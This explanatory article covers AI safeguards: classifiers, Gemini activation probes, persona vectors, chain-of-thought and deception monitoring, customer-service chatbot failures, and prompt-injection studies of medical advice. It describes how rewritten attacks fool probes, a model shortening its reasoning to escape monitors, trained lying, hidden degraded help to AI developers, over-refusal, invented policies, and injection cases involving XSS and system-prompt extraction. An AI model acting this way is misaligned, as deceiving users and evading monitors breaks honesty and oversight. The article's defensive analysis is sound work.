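In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic defends its biology classifier by saying that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. It also argues that beneficial and harmful work in biology can look alike. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists had to isolate the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In August 2026 the company added more detailed exceptions to the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by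 about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results should now mostly get through.

Anthropic's classifiers still block research questions in virology, toxicology and drug design. Anthropic has begun to offer verified organisations access with looser safeguards, through one programme for security work and another for the life sciences. This is sensible, because a classifier can't determine from the text alone whether a question about a toxin comes from a drug company. The programmes do little for a student or a small laboratory that can't get verified.

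One safeguard was harder to defend because Anthropic hid it. At launch, Anthropic made Fable 5 give worse help to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models, without telling them. After an outcry, the company told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." It made the safeguard visible within days. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals. Hidden degradation is particularly bad for deployers, who would see their chatbot get worse and have no way to find out why.

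Determined testers have repeatedly found ways past the classifiers. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and aims to make them hard to find, narrow in effect and quick to repair. When Fable 5 returned, the company said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is also drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily an attacker can use them and how easily others can find them. The Amazon bypass would presumably score low on the first criterion. A shared scale might have settled the argument in less than two weeks, if the government had accepted it.

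The classifiers also cover only what is written into a constitution. The two papers tested them on weapons questions, and Anthropic has since added hacking and a few other categories. It can extend the list quickly, as it did with the biology exceptions, but the list consists of things that people might misuse. Deployers have to look for other failures themselves, such as a made-up returns policy, excessive praise for a bad business plan or an unintentionally wrong drug dose.

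## Google DeepMind's probes inside Gemini

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind screens traffic to its models with probes. Its researchers have published a detailed account of how they built the probes for Gemini and where the probes fail.

A language model processes text in layers of arithmetic. It represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which each layer revises. By the middle of the model, these numbers reflect the context as well as the word itself, so "shoot" has different activations in a question about wedding photographs than in a threat. Nobody chose what any single number should stand for, but many properties of a text show up as a particular combination of the numbers, which a probe can learn to recognise.

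### From activations to a probability

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. For a token with activations $x_1$ to $x_d$, the probability is

$$p=\sigma(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_dx_d+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are the same for every token, and $\sigma$ maps any total to a number between 0 and 1.

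Suppose a model has only three activations per token, and the probe has weights of 0.8, −0.4 and 1.2 and a constant of −1.5. A token with activations 2, −1 and 0.5 gives 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.1, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability of 75%. A token with activations 0.5, 1 and 0.5 gives −0.9, which becomes a probability of 29%.

To find the probe's weights, engineers collect conversations that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, run them through the language model and save the activations. A program starts with arbitrary weights, compares the probe's probabilities with the labels, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The language model doesn't change. The Gemini team trained its probes on only 3,175 prompts.

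A linear probe adds only a few thousand multiplications per token to the model's own computation, while a separate language model monitoring the same conversation does billions. An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can build a probe, but a deployer that rents its model can't. The probe's weights fit only one model. If that model is retrained, its internal values may mean something slightly different, so the engineers have to check the probe again and probably retrain it.

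### Looking for cyberattacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult for any monitor because attackers and defenders ask about the same things. A student asking how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 uses much the same vocabulary as someone planning a break-in.

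Because real attacks are rare, the team gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. It gave a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half the weight of a missed attack.

The attacks in the training data were mostly short, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so the team also tested the probes on very long prompts of computer code. Some of these had a harmful request at the start, at the end or between two blocks of code. The team avoided training on such prompts because their activations take up so much memory. Training one probe design on them took 22 times as many computing resources.

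### Averages and spikes

A probe scores every token, and these scores must be combined into one score for the whole prompt. Averaging them works for short prompts, but in a long prompt the harmless tokens can drown out a harmful passage. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a single odd token can then raise a false alarm. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a million-token prompt would have a 63% chance of raising a false alarm.

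As a compromise, the team chose a probe that slides a ten-token window along the prompt, averages the scores in each window, and keeps the highest average. In the invented example below, an ordinary token scores −1, each of the ten tokens in a harmful passage scores 5, and one harmless token scores 6. A final score above 0 triggers the alarm.

| Prompt | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest ten-token average |
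|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, with a harmful passage | 2.0 | 5 | 5 |
| 100,000 tokens, with a harmful passage | −1.0 | 5 | 5 |
| 100,000 harmless tokens, with one odd score | −1.0 | 6 | −0.3 |

Only the last method gets all three right. The real probe also learns which tokens deserve more weight. If $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its weight, the prompt's score is

$$\max_t\;\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j}$$

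The test results followed the same pattern. The table also includes three Gemini models that the team prompted to act as monitors. In the "rewritten attacks", Gemini 2.5 Pro hid each harmful request inside a story. The last column combines these errors with several others, using the team's weights.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
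|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe with learned weights, average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Chosen probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 2.2% |
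| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

### Nearly as good, and far cheaper

The team writes that its best probes perform about as well as Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The performance comparison seems fair because the margins of error are wide. The team also writes that one variant beat every language model, but in its main results Flash and Pro both have lower weighted errors than any probe.

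The overall figure combines some very different results. When a conversation began innocently and became harmful over several turns, the chosen probe missed 26% of attacks and Flash missed 14%. But on harmless security questions, the probe raised half as many false alarms as Flash.

The chosen probe also flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding prompts, which is too many if every alarm blocks a user. The team therefore tested a cascade like Anthropic's, except that the probe also decides the clearly harmful cases and passes only the uncertain ones to Flash. This cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone while using Flash on less than a tenth of the prompts. The team estimates that such a combination can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost.

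Google has since put probes to detect cyberattacks into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. The published error rates come from test sets, so they don't measure how often these probes raise an alarm in live use or what share of those alarms are correct. The study covered only what users send and left probes that check the model's replies to later work.

### Watching a chatbot's character

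Developers can also use activations to monitor the chatbot's own character. In August 2025 Anthropic's researchers described persona vectors, each of which represents one trait, such as flattery. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training methods, an automated process needs only a plain description of the trait to produce one. It collects replies that show the trait and replies that don't, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

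$$v=\bar{h}_{\text{with trait}}-\bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

In a model with three activations, flattering replies might average (3, 1, 0) and candid ones (1, 1, 1). The vector is then (2, 0, −1). To score a new reply, a program multiplies its average activations by the vector, number by number, and adds the results. The flattering average scores 6 and the candid one scores 1. A new reply with activations (2.5, 1, 0.2) scores 4.8, about three-quarters of the way from candid to flattering.

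A persona vector is therefore much like a linear probe, except that its weights come from a subtraction instead of repeated adjustment. A developer could plot the average score for each new version of a chatbot before release. Doing this might have given OpenAI another warning in April 2025.

The score depends on which replies went into the vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted flattering replies of this kind by type and found that few offered emotional validation. A vector built from them may be poor at detecting a chatbot that endorses a user's fears or anger. The same study found that the vectors keep changing as a model trains, mostly early on, and that the changes correspond to different versions of the trait. A developer should probably recompute the vector after a major retraining.

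A trait-by-trait approach also requires the developer to know which traits to watch. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a more general measure. They had three open models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, play up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and averaged the activations for each. They then subtracted the average across all characters from the model's activations when it was not playing a character. The result measures how far a model has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant.

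Requests for code or practical instructions kept the models in that role. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature pulled them away from it. In one test with a simulated user in distress, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifted further from the role as the conversation went on and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues found that keeping the activations within their normal range along this axis made the model's replies safer in that test, and reduced harmful or bizarre replies across their tests without making the models less capable.

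Monitoring the axis has the advantage of detecting changes of character that nobody specified in advance. But drift isn't always a fault. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), which reviews this work, notes only that drift can coincide with undesirable behaviour. A user who asks for a bedtime story told by a pirate also moves the model away from its usual role, as does a company that deliberately gives its chatbot a colourful personality. An operator would need to learn what is normal for its own service before setting an alarm.

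### Can a disguise fool a probe?

If a model can answer a disguised request, the request's meaning must be somewhere in its activations. This is the main reason to expect monitors that read activations to be harder to fool than monitors that read text.

The Gemini results support this only in part. On known jailbreaks, the chosen probe missed 2.4% of attacks, while Flash, which read the text, missed 8.7%. On attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42.5%, twice as many as Flash. The team had checked that Gemini still gave harmful answers to these stories, so the model had evidently understood them. The probe probably failed because its training examples were more direct. A probe can miss a disguised request even if the activations contain its meaning, because it detects only patterns that resemble its training data.

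### When the model hides something

Monitors may also need to detect deception by the model itself, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can search this text for signs of bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by safety researchers, called the method promising but possibly fragile. In March 2026 it still looked fairly safe, because OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote there. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described a substantial decline in monitorability. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write down anything incriminating, and much better at controlling its reasoning (it scored 60.9% against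 16.1%, according to the news site Forkast). When testers told Astra that a monitor was present, it sometimes shortened its reasoning and escaped detection. OpenAI pointed out that most of this evidence comes from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But even a full chain of thought can mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which another model checked records of Astra's violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only Astra's actions, and 51% when it also saw the reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expects such monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent, and AISI's *How AI systems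 are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend. OpenAI is now studying activation monitoring as an alternative.

The best evidence for that alternative comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model had stated something it had reason to believe was false. They then tested the probes on AI agents, some of which had instructions to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's. After each action, they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user didn't ask for, and compared the probe's scores when they supplied the answer "Yes" and when they supplied "No". In one set of tests, a harmful step scored higher than a harmless one 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

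That lead is small, and the text monitors weren't allowed to read the agents' reasoning. The team also left out some leading commercial models as monitors because those models blocked too many requests.

In another, more convincing experiment, two models used the same words to deny having the same hidden goal. One was telling the truth, and the other was lying because the researchers had trained it to have that goal. No monitor that reads only the text could tell the two denials apart, but a probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, so the activations clearly contained information that was missing from the text.

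Other studies show that a probe can easily learn the wrong thing. Researchers often create training examples by telling a model to be honest in half of them and to lie in the other half. The probe may then learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie, and *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found signs of this. Its probes responded to deceptive instructions whether or not the model went on to deceive. Probes trained on plainly written examples also failed after trivial changes of style. Adding examples in four other styles largely fixed this, even for styles that were not in the training data.

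Deception is harder to detect when a model has learned it because training rewarded it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes that simple probes do very well on lies that a model is instructed to tell, but that several studies report failures under training pressure. In one result it cites, the average score across four models fell to 0.376, where guessing would give 0.5. Researchers disagree about whether the model learned to hide what it knows or the probe was trained on too narrow a set of examples. A score below 0.5 fits the second explanation better, because a probe that is wrong more often than chance is still detecting a signal but misinterpreting it.

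Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more varied examples than most earlier studies, and their probes worked in a test with hidden goals where earlier ones had failed. But most of their examples were still artificial, so a developer would need to try the probes on its own chatbot's conversations. The probes also detect only statements that the model has reason to believe are false. If a shop's chatbot repeats "365 days" to a customer from an outdated document, it isn't lying, so a lie detector wouldn't catch the mistake.

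## Customer-service chatbots and the limits of their authority

If a shop's chatbot gives a customer the wrong returns period, the shop may have to compensate the customer. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to pay a customer after its chatbot misstated a refund rule. A company that rents its model still decides what the chatbot can do, what other software does with the chatbot's text, and when a person takes over.

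The five incidents below had different causes, and only Air Canada lost a legal case.

| Chatbot | What happened | What failed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, 2022 | It misstated a refund rule | The information it gave about policy | The airline had to pay C$812.02 |
| Chevrolet dealer, 2023 | It "agreed" to sell a car for $1 | Limits on what it would discuss | Mockery, and a shutdown |
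| DPD, 2024 | It swore at a customer's prompting | An update, according to DPD | Mockery, and a partial shutdown |
| Lenovo, 2025 | Its replies could carry code into an employee's browser | The software that stored and displayed replies | A risk to the support system, which researchers reported |
| Eurostar, 2025 | It revealed its system prompt and displayed code | Checks on the server | No demonstrated harm to customers |

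### Air Canada's refund rule

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. It replied that people who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that said the fare couldn't be claimed after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week and spent months emailing the airline. An employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund.

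In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a claim of negligent misrepresentation. A customer making such a claim has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all of this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

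The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, the difference it calculated between the fares he paid and the bereavement fares. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but never produced the relevant part. The decision therefore leaves open whether a clearly worded term would have protected the airline.

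This was a small-claims case, and Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) notes that it doesn't bind courts in England and Wales, though they would probably reason similarly. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), likewise tells businesses in its guidance that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if somebody else designed the agent, and warns of fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A company also can't escape responsibility simply by saying that its chatbot had no authority to waive a fee. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* argues that a statement can mislead a customer who reasonably relied on it even if it doesn't change the contract.

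The Air Canada decision doesn't establish that a language model invented a policy, although later accounts, including PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), treat the case that way. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An outdated scripted answer would explain the error equally well. The support bot of Cursor, a company that makes programming software, is a clearer example of invention. In April 2025, it told a customer that each subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such rule, and a co-founder corrected the bot on Reddit.

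### Pranks on a car dealer and a parcel company

In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, noticed that the chat window on a California Chevrolet dealer's website used ChatGPT. He asked it to write some computer code, and it did. After his screenshots spread, other people tried the chatbot, and one of them got it to agree to sell a car for a dollar.

The next day Fullpath, the chatbot's supplier, received an automatic alert about unusual traffic on the dealer's site. An employee then found a post about the prank, and Fullpath shut down the chatbot on that site, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023). The alert was based on the number of visits, so it went off only after a crowd had arrived. A check for replies unrelated to cars could have caught White's conversation the day before.

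Fullpath's chief executive said that most attempts had failed, and Business Insider saw logs in which the chatbot often refused. The evidence for the successful attempts is mostly screenshots. When The Autopian, a car website, tried the chatbot about a day later, it was turning away questions unrelated to cars.

No customer got a car for a dollar, and Business Insider noted that the deal wasn't legally binding. A claim based on it would probably also fail because, unlike Moffatt, someone who coaxes a chatbot into an absurd price could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on it. Believable mistakes are therefore likely to cost a company more, and they are harder to notice because nobody shares them as a joke.

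A month later Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the parcel company DPD, got its chatbot to swear, write a poem about its own uselessness and call DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. Fortune (2024) reported that the chatbot said it was not allowed to swear, but swore anyway when Beauchamp asked. If that rule existed, it was probably only an instruction to the model. A simple word filter on the output would have enforced it.

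The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that DPD blamed a system update from the day before and disabled the AI part of the chat. One post about the incident got 800,000 views in 24 hours. DPD didn't explain what the update had changed, so the chatbot may have been easy to provoke all along. If the update was to blame, a few rude test messages before release would probably have revealed the problem. Switching off the AI caused little disruption, because customers could still reach human operators by phone or WhatsApp.

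### Code in the chat window

Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. In August 2025 researchers at the news site Cybernews reported that they could get it to include working code in a reply. Lenovo's server saved the reply with the code intact. If the customer asked for a human, the employee's browser would open the conversation and run the code. This is called cross-site scripting, in which a browser runs text that someone supplied as if it were part of the web page's own code.

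The code could send the attacker the employee's session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a person logged in. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) warns that an attacker could then have entered the support system as that employee and perhaps read other customers' chats. The researchers also suggested that an attacker might be able to run commands on Lenovo's machines, but they didn't test this. Lenovo confirmed the flaw and said it had fixed it "without putting our customers at risk".

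A classifier trained to detect dangerous topics might well have allowed the exchange, which contained nothing about weapons or violence. The model followed an instruction it should have ignored, but the damage depended on ordinary web software running the reply as code.

Eurostar's chatbot had a similar weakness. Ross Donald of the security company Pen Test Partners found that the server checked only the newest message in a conversation and trusted the customer's browser to supply the earlier ones unchanged. By altering an earlier message, someone could get forbidden text past the filter and make the chatbot reveal its system prompt. The chat window also displayed code from the model's replies, and the server didn't properly check the identifiers of conversations and messages. Willing (2025) reports in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* that Pen Test Partners confirmed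 the repairs before publishing, although Donald wrote that he didn't know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

Eurostar replied that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. A developer of the red-teaming tool Promptfoo, who writes as mldangelo, argues that most of the findings weren't vulnerabilities, because Donald hadn't obtained anyone else's data or made the chatbot do anything it wasn't authorised to do. The developer adds that some companies publish their system prompts anyway, and that code running only in the attacker's own browser harms nobody else.

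That is a fair account of what Donald demonstrated. But mldangelo accepts that the display flaw could become serious if support staff opened the conversations, which is how the Lenovo attack worked. A company could create that danger just by adding a button for reaching a human, so it makes sense to fix the flaw while it is still harmless.

Reports from outside researchers are one of the cheapest ways for a company to find faults, but Eurostar was slow to respond to this one. Donald reported the flaws on June 11, 2025 and followed up a week later, but got no answer to either message. After a colleague contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn, the company, which had changed its reporting system in the meantime, said it had no record of the report. At one point it also suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail.

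### Software that doesn't trust the chatbot

Donald calls the necessary fixes "not exotic", because web developers already use them for text that strangers type into forms. Before displaying a reply, the server converts any characters that a browser would treat as code into plain text. The browser can also block scripts or images from unapproved sources. Cybernews recommends restricting which characters customers may type as well, but that is awkward in a chat, where someone may have a good reason to paste an odd error message, whereas cleaning the output works whatever the customer typed.

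Eurostar's chatbot wrote web code to link to help articles. It would be safer for the model to name an article and for the server to build the link from its own list. The server should also keep its own copy of the conversation, so nobody can alter earlier messages in a browser.

Similarly, the server should take prices and policies from the database the company uses for its own accounts, and display them in fixed wording. If Air Canada's chatbot and bereavement page had used the same record, they couldn't have contradicted each other.

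It is safest to assume that a determined customer can get a chatbot to attempt anything it has the power to do. The company should therefore give it only the rights its job requires, a rule known as least privilege, and have other software approve each action. Even a minor feature can need this protection. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire tested chatbots that email customers a copy of their chat. Some didn't properly check who was asking, so he could make a company send a fraudulent message from its own address.

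### One refund request

Suppose a customer of the kettle shop wants to return a $40 kettle 20 days after delivery. The shop allows 14 days, but she has persuaded the chatbot that the limit is 365.

The customer logs in before the chat starts, so the server can identify her account. It gives the model only the orders from that account. If she claims to be another customer, the model may respond as if that were true, but it can't look up the other person's orders.

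The model can't issue refunds. It can only send the server a short request with an order number and a reason, much as if the customer had filled in a form. The server ignores any amount, deadline or manager's approval that the model adds.

The server then checks the order against the database. The order belongs to her account and the shop hasn't refunded it, but 20 days is over the 14-day limit, so the server refuses. Her manipulation of the chatbot doesn't affect this decision, because the server never reads the conversation.

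If she had asked on day 10, the server would have taken the amount from the payment record and shown her a confirmation button outside the chat. After she pressed it, the server would have sent $40 to the card she paid with. If a planted product review made the model request a refund she didn't want, she could stop it by not pressing the button. Whoever planted the review couldn't collect the money even if she pressed it, because the refund could only go to her card.

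Manipulation can still affect what the chatbot writes. It might reply "Your refund is approved" after the server has refused, and an honest customer who received the same message might rely on it. The shop can reduce this risk by displaying the server's decision and the returns policy in a separate box, and by holding back replies that mention a different deadline or amount. These checks are weaker than the server's check on the refund itself because, as Mondaq points out, a chatbot can describe a policy correctly and still apply it wrongly to a particular customer.

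Now suppose the kettle arrived broken. The database can't confirm this, so the server passes the case to an employee. The employee should see the order record alongside the conversation, which should be shown as plain text so that the browser doesn't run any code in it, as it could with Lena's replies.

### The price of caution

Eurostar's chatbot could do little harm because it had few capabilities. Customers notice such limits, and Beauchamp complained that DPD's chatbot was "utterly useless at answering any queries". The kettle shop could make its chatbot more helpful by letting it settle small damage claims without involving an employee.

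Suppose the shop receives 1,000 such claims a month, and an employee who costs $20 an hour spends ten minutes on each one. Of these claims, 700 are for $30 or less and 950 are for $150 or less. Another 20 customers make dishonest claims, each for the highest amount the chatbot can approve. If employees would catch all 20 at no extra cost, the invented figures work out as follows:

| Largest claim the chatbot can approve | Honest claims left for employees | Cost of employees | Lost to dishonest claims | Total |
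|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $3,333 | $0 | $3,333 |
| $30 | 300 | $1,000 | $600 | $1,600 |
| $150 | 50 | $167 | $3,000 | $3,167 |

The $30 limit is the cheapest of the three. The higher limit saves another $833 in wages but loses another $2,400 to dishonest claims. Dishonest customers can lie to the chatbot about the damage, as they could to a human, so they don't need a clever prompt.

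The loss could be much larger if someone posts the trick online, as people did with the Chevrolet chatbot. At $30 each, 2,000 dishonest claims would cost $60,000, so the server also needs to limit the total number of claims the chatbot can approve. The chatbot normally approves about 23 honest claims a day. If the server sent every claim after the fiftieth each day to an employee, the loss would stay below $1,500 a day.

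Low limits work only if the company has enough employees to handle the remaining cases. A shop that lowered its chatbot's limit from $30 to $0 would more than triple the number of honest claims waiting for its employees. The CMA also expects human oversight of customer-facing output, according to *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a summary by the law firm RPC. *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that from January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers who are stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call them back.

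## Manipulated medical advice, tested on models and physicians

A shop can let ordinary software decide on refunds so that a manipulated chatbot can't give money away. Medical advice is harder to protect because a patient can act on the words alone. For example, a pregnant woman may take a dangerous drug because a chatbot told her it was safe, and no other system has to approve that decision.

One common safeguard is to have a clinician check the chatbot's recommendations, as with a prescription-renewal chatbot in Utah. Whether this works depends on how easily someone can manipulate the model and whether the clinician would notice the manipulated advice.

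### Twelve simulated patients

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested three small models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. Health services with little money often use models of this size. The team wrote 12 scenarios, each with a simulated patient and an unsuitable treatment that an attacker wants the model to recommend. The scenarios ranged in severity from recommending red ginseng, a herbal remedy, for diabetes or high blood pressure to recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

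Every dialogue had six turns. The patient described a complaint, went through an assessment and asked for treatment. The model gave its main recommendation in turn 4, answered a question about safety in turn 5 and gave follow-up advice in turn 6. In half the dialogues, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message in turn 3, just before it reached the model. In most scenarios, this prompt injection used the patient's details to make the treatment seem appropriate. For the most dangerous treatments, it supplied invented guidelines or invented reviews of clinical trials.

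The team ran each scenario three times on each model with the injection and three times without, producing 108 manipulated dialogues and 108 controls. The models gave unsafe advice in turn 4 in 102 of the manipulated dialogues (94.4%) and in four of the controls (3.7%). In 75 of the manipulated dialogues (69.4%), they still gave unsafe advice in turn 6, after the patient had asked about safety.

| Treatment the attacker wanted | Manipulated dialogues | Unsafe advice in turn 4 | Unsafe advice in turn 6 |
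|---|---|---|---|
| Red ginseng | 45 | 100% | 91.1% |
| Oxycodone, an opioid, for coughs and minor pain | 36 | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| Thalidomide or methotrexate in pregnancy | 18 | 83.3% | 61.1% |
| Meperidine, an opioid, with an antidepressant that makes it toxic | 9 | 100% | 55.6% |

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave the unsafe advice every time. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 dialogues and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

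The attack didn't cause all of the bad advice in turn 6. In the oxycodone scenarios, the models had made mildly inappropriate recommendations in 10 of the 36 control dialogues by that point, compared with 18 of the 36 manipulated ones. The 108 dialogues also repeat the same 12 situations, so the percentages could have been quite different with another set of scenarios.

### Mistakes in the paper and the press

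The paper contains some inconsistencies that don't affect its main result. It reports unsafe advice in 33 of 36 dialogues in the extremely harmful scenarios and 42 of 45 in the highly harmful ones. But it lists five extremely harmful scenarios and four highly harmful ones, so at nine dialogues per scenario the totals should be 45 and 36. Either the team swapped the two labels, or it moved one scenario to another level when counting. In both cases, the attack failed three times at each level, so it succeeded in about 92% of dialogues at one level and 93% at the other. The paper also reports four unsafe replies among the controls overall, but only one in its breakdown by type of treatment.

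Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) overstated the results. It reported that the manipulated advice persisted in over 80% of cases for all three models, but the rate was 86.1% for Gemini, 83.3% for GPT-4o-mini and only 38.9% for Claude 3 Haiku. It also reported that more than 94% of the tested interactions led to unsafe responses. The actual share was 106 of 216, or 49%, because half of the interactions were controls.

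### Five runs on larger models

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried the thalidomide scenario on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the leading models of the time. This time, code in the web browser added the hidden instructions to the patient's first message, as a malicious browser extension might do. GPT-5 and Gemini each recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude did so in four of five. In Claude's remaining run, the injected instructions began to influence its replies before it corrected itself. None of the models recommended the drug in the 15 control runs.

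Five successes in five runs are enough to show that the attack wasn't a fluke, since an attack that worked half the time would succeed five times in a row only about 3% of the time. But five runs are too few to show how reliable it is, because an attack that worked 70% of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in six. The team had also refined its method after the first experiment, so the results don't show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was easier to manipulate than the small Claude model that had refused to recommend thalidomide.

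### What the attacker has to control

An attacker who can change what a patient sends from a browser can usually also change what the patient sees. A malicious extension could replace the model's warning about thalidomide with a recommendation, and even a perfectly robust model wouldn't protect the patient from this. Manipulating the model itself does give the attacker one advantage, because the model's answers to the patient's questions will then fluently support the bad advice.

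The attack also bypassed the ranking of instructions that developers now teach their models, because the added text was inside the patient's own message and the model could not tell who had written it.

The experiment is more worrying as a sign of what might happen when an attacker controls only part of the input, such as a document the patient uploads. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested something closer to this by giving four models images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The image or the accompanying text contained a hidden instruction to report the organ as healthy. This instruction raised the share of cancers missed from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the hidden text was too small or faint for a person to notice easily. Hospitals often receive scans from outside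 clinics, so an attacker might not need access to the hospital's own systems.

The models in both studies also ran without the safeguards a careful deployer would add. Lee and colleagues argue that manipulated advice is hard to tell from normal advice, so the main defence should be to prevent the injection rather than filter the recommendations. This is reasonable for ginseng, which many people take and which has some weak evidence behind it. It is less convincing for thalidomide in pregnancy or meperidine with the wrong antidepressant, because these dangers are well known and a server could check each recommended drug against a list of them, even if the injection succeeded.

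The risk also depends on whether the patient can act on the advice. Seven of the 12 scenarios involved prescription drugs, so unless the patient had some left over at home, a prescriber and a pharmacist would normally have had a chance to object. The other five involved only ginseng, which patients can buy without a prescription. In those scenarios the attack always worked and the advice was most likely to persist. A cancer patient who takes ginseng instead of proper treatment could be seriously harmed without any clinician having seen the recommendation.

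### No repeat on the models of 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models than the six Lee's team tested, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on models from 2026. The nearest evidence comes from *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, which reports on 120 answers that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave to ordinary, unmanipulated questions. Clinicians found a safety risk in seven answers. All seven risks were minor, and four came from DeepSeek-V3.2.

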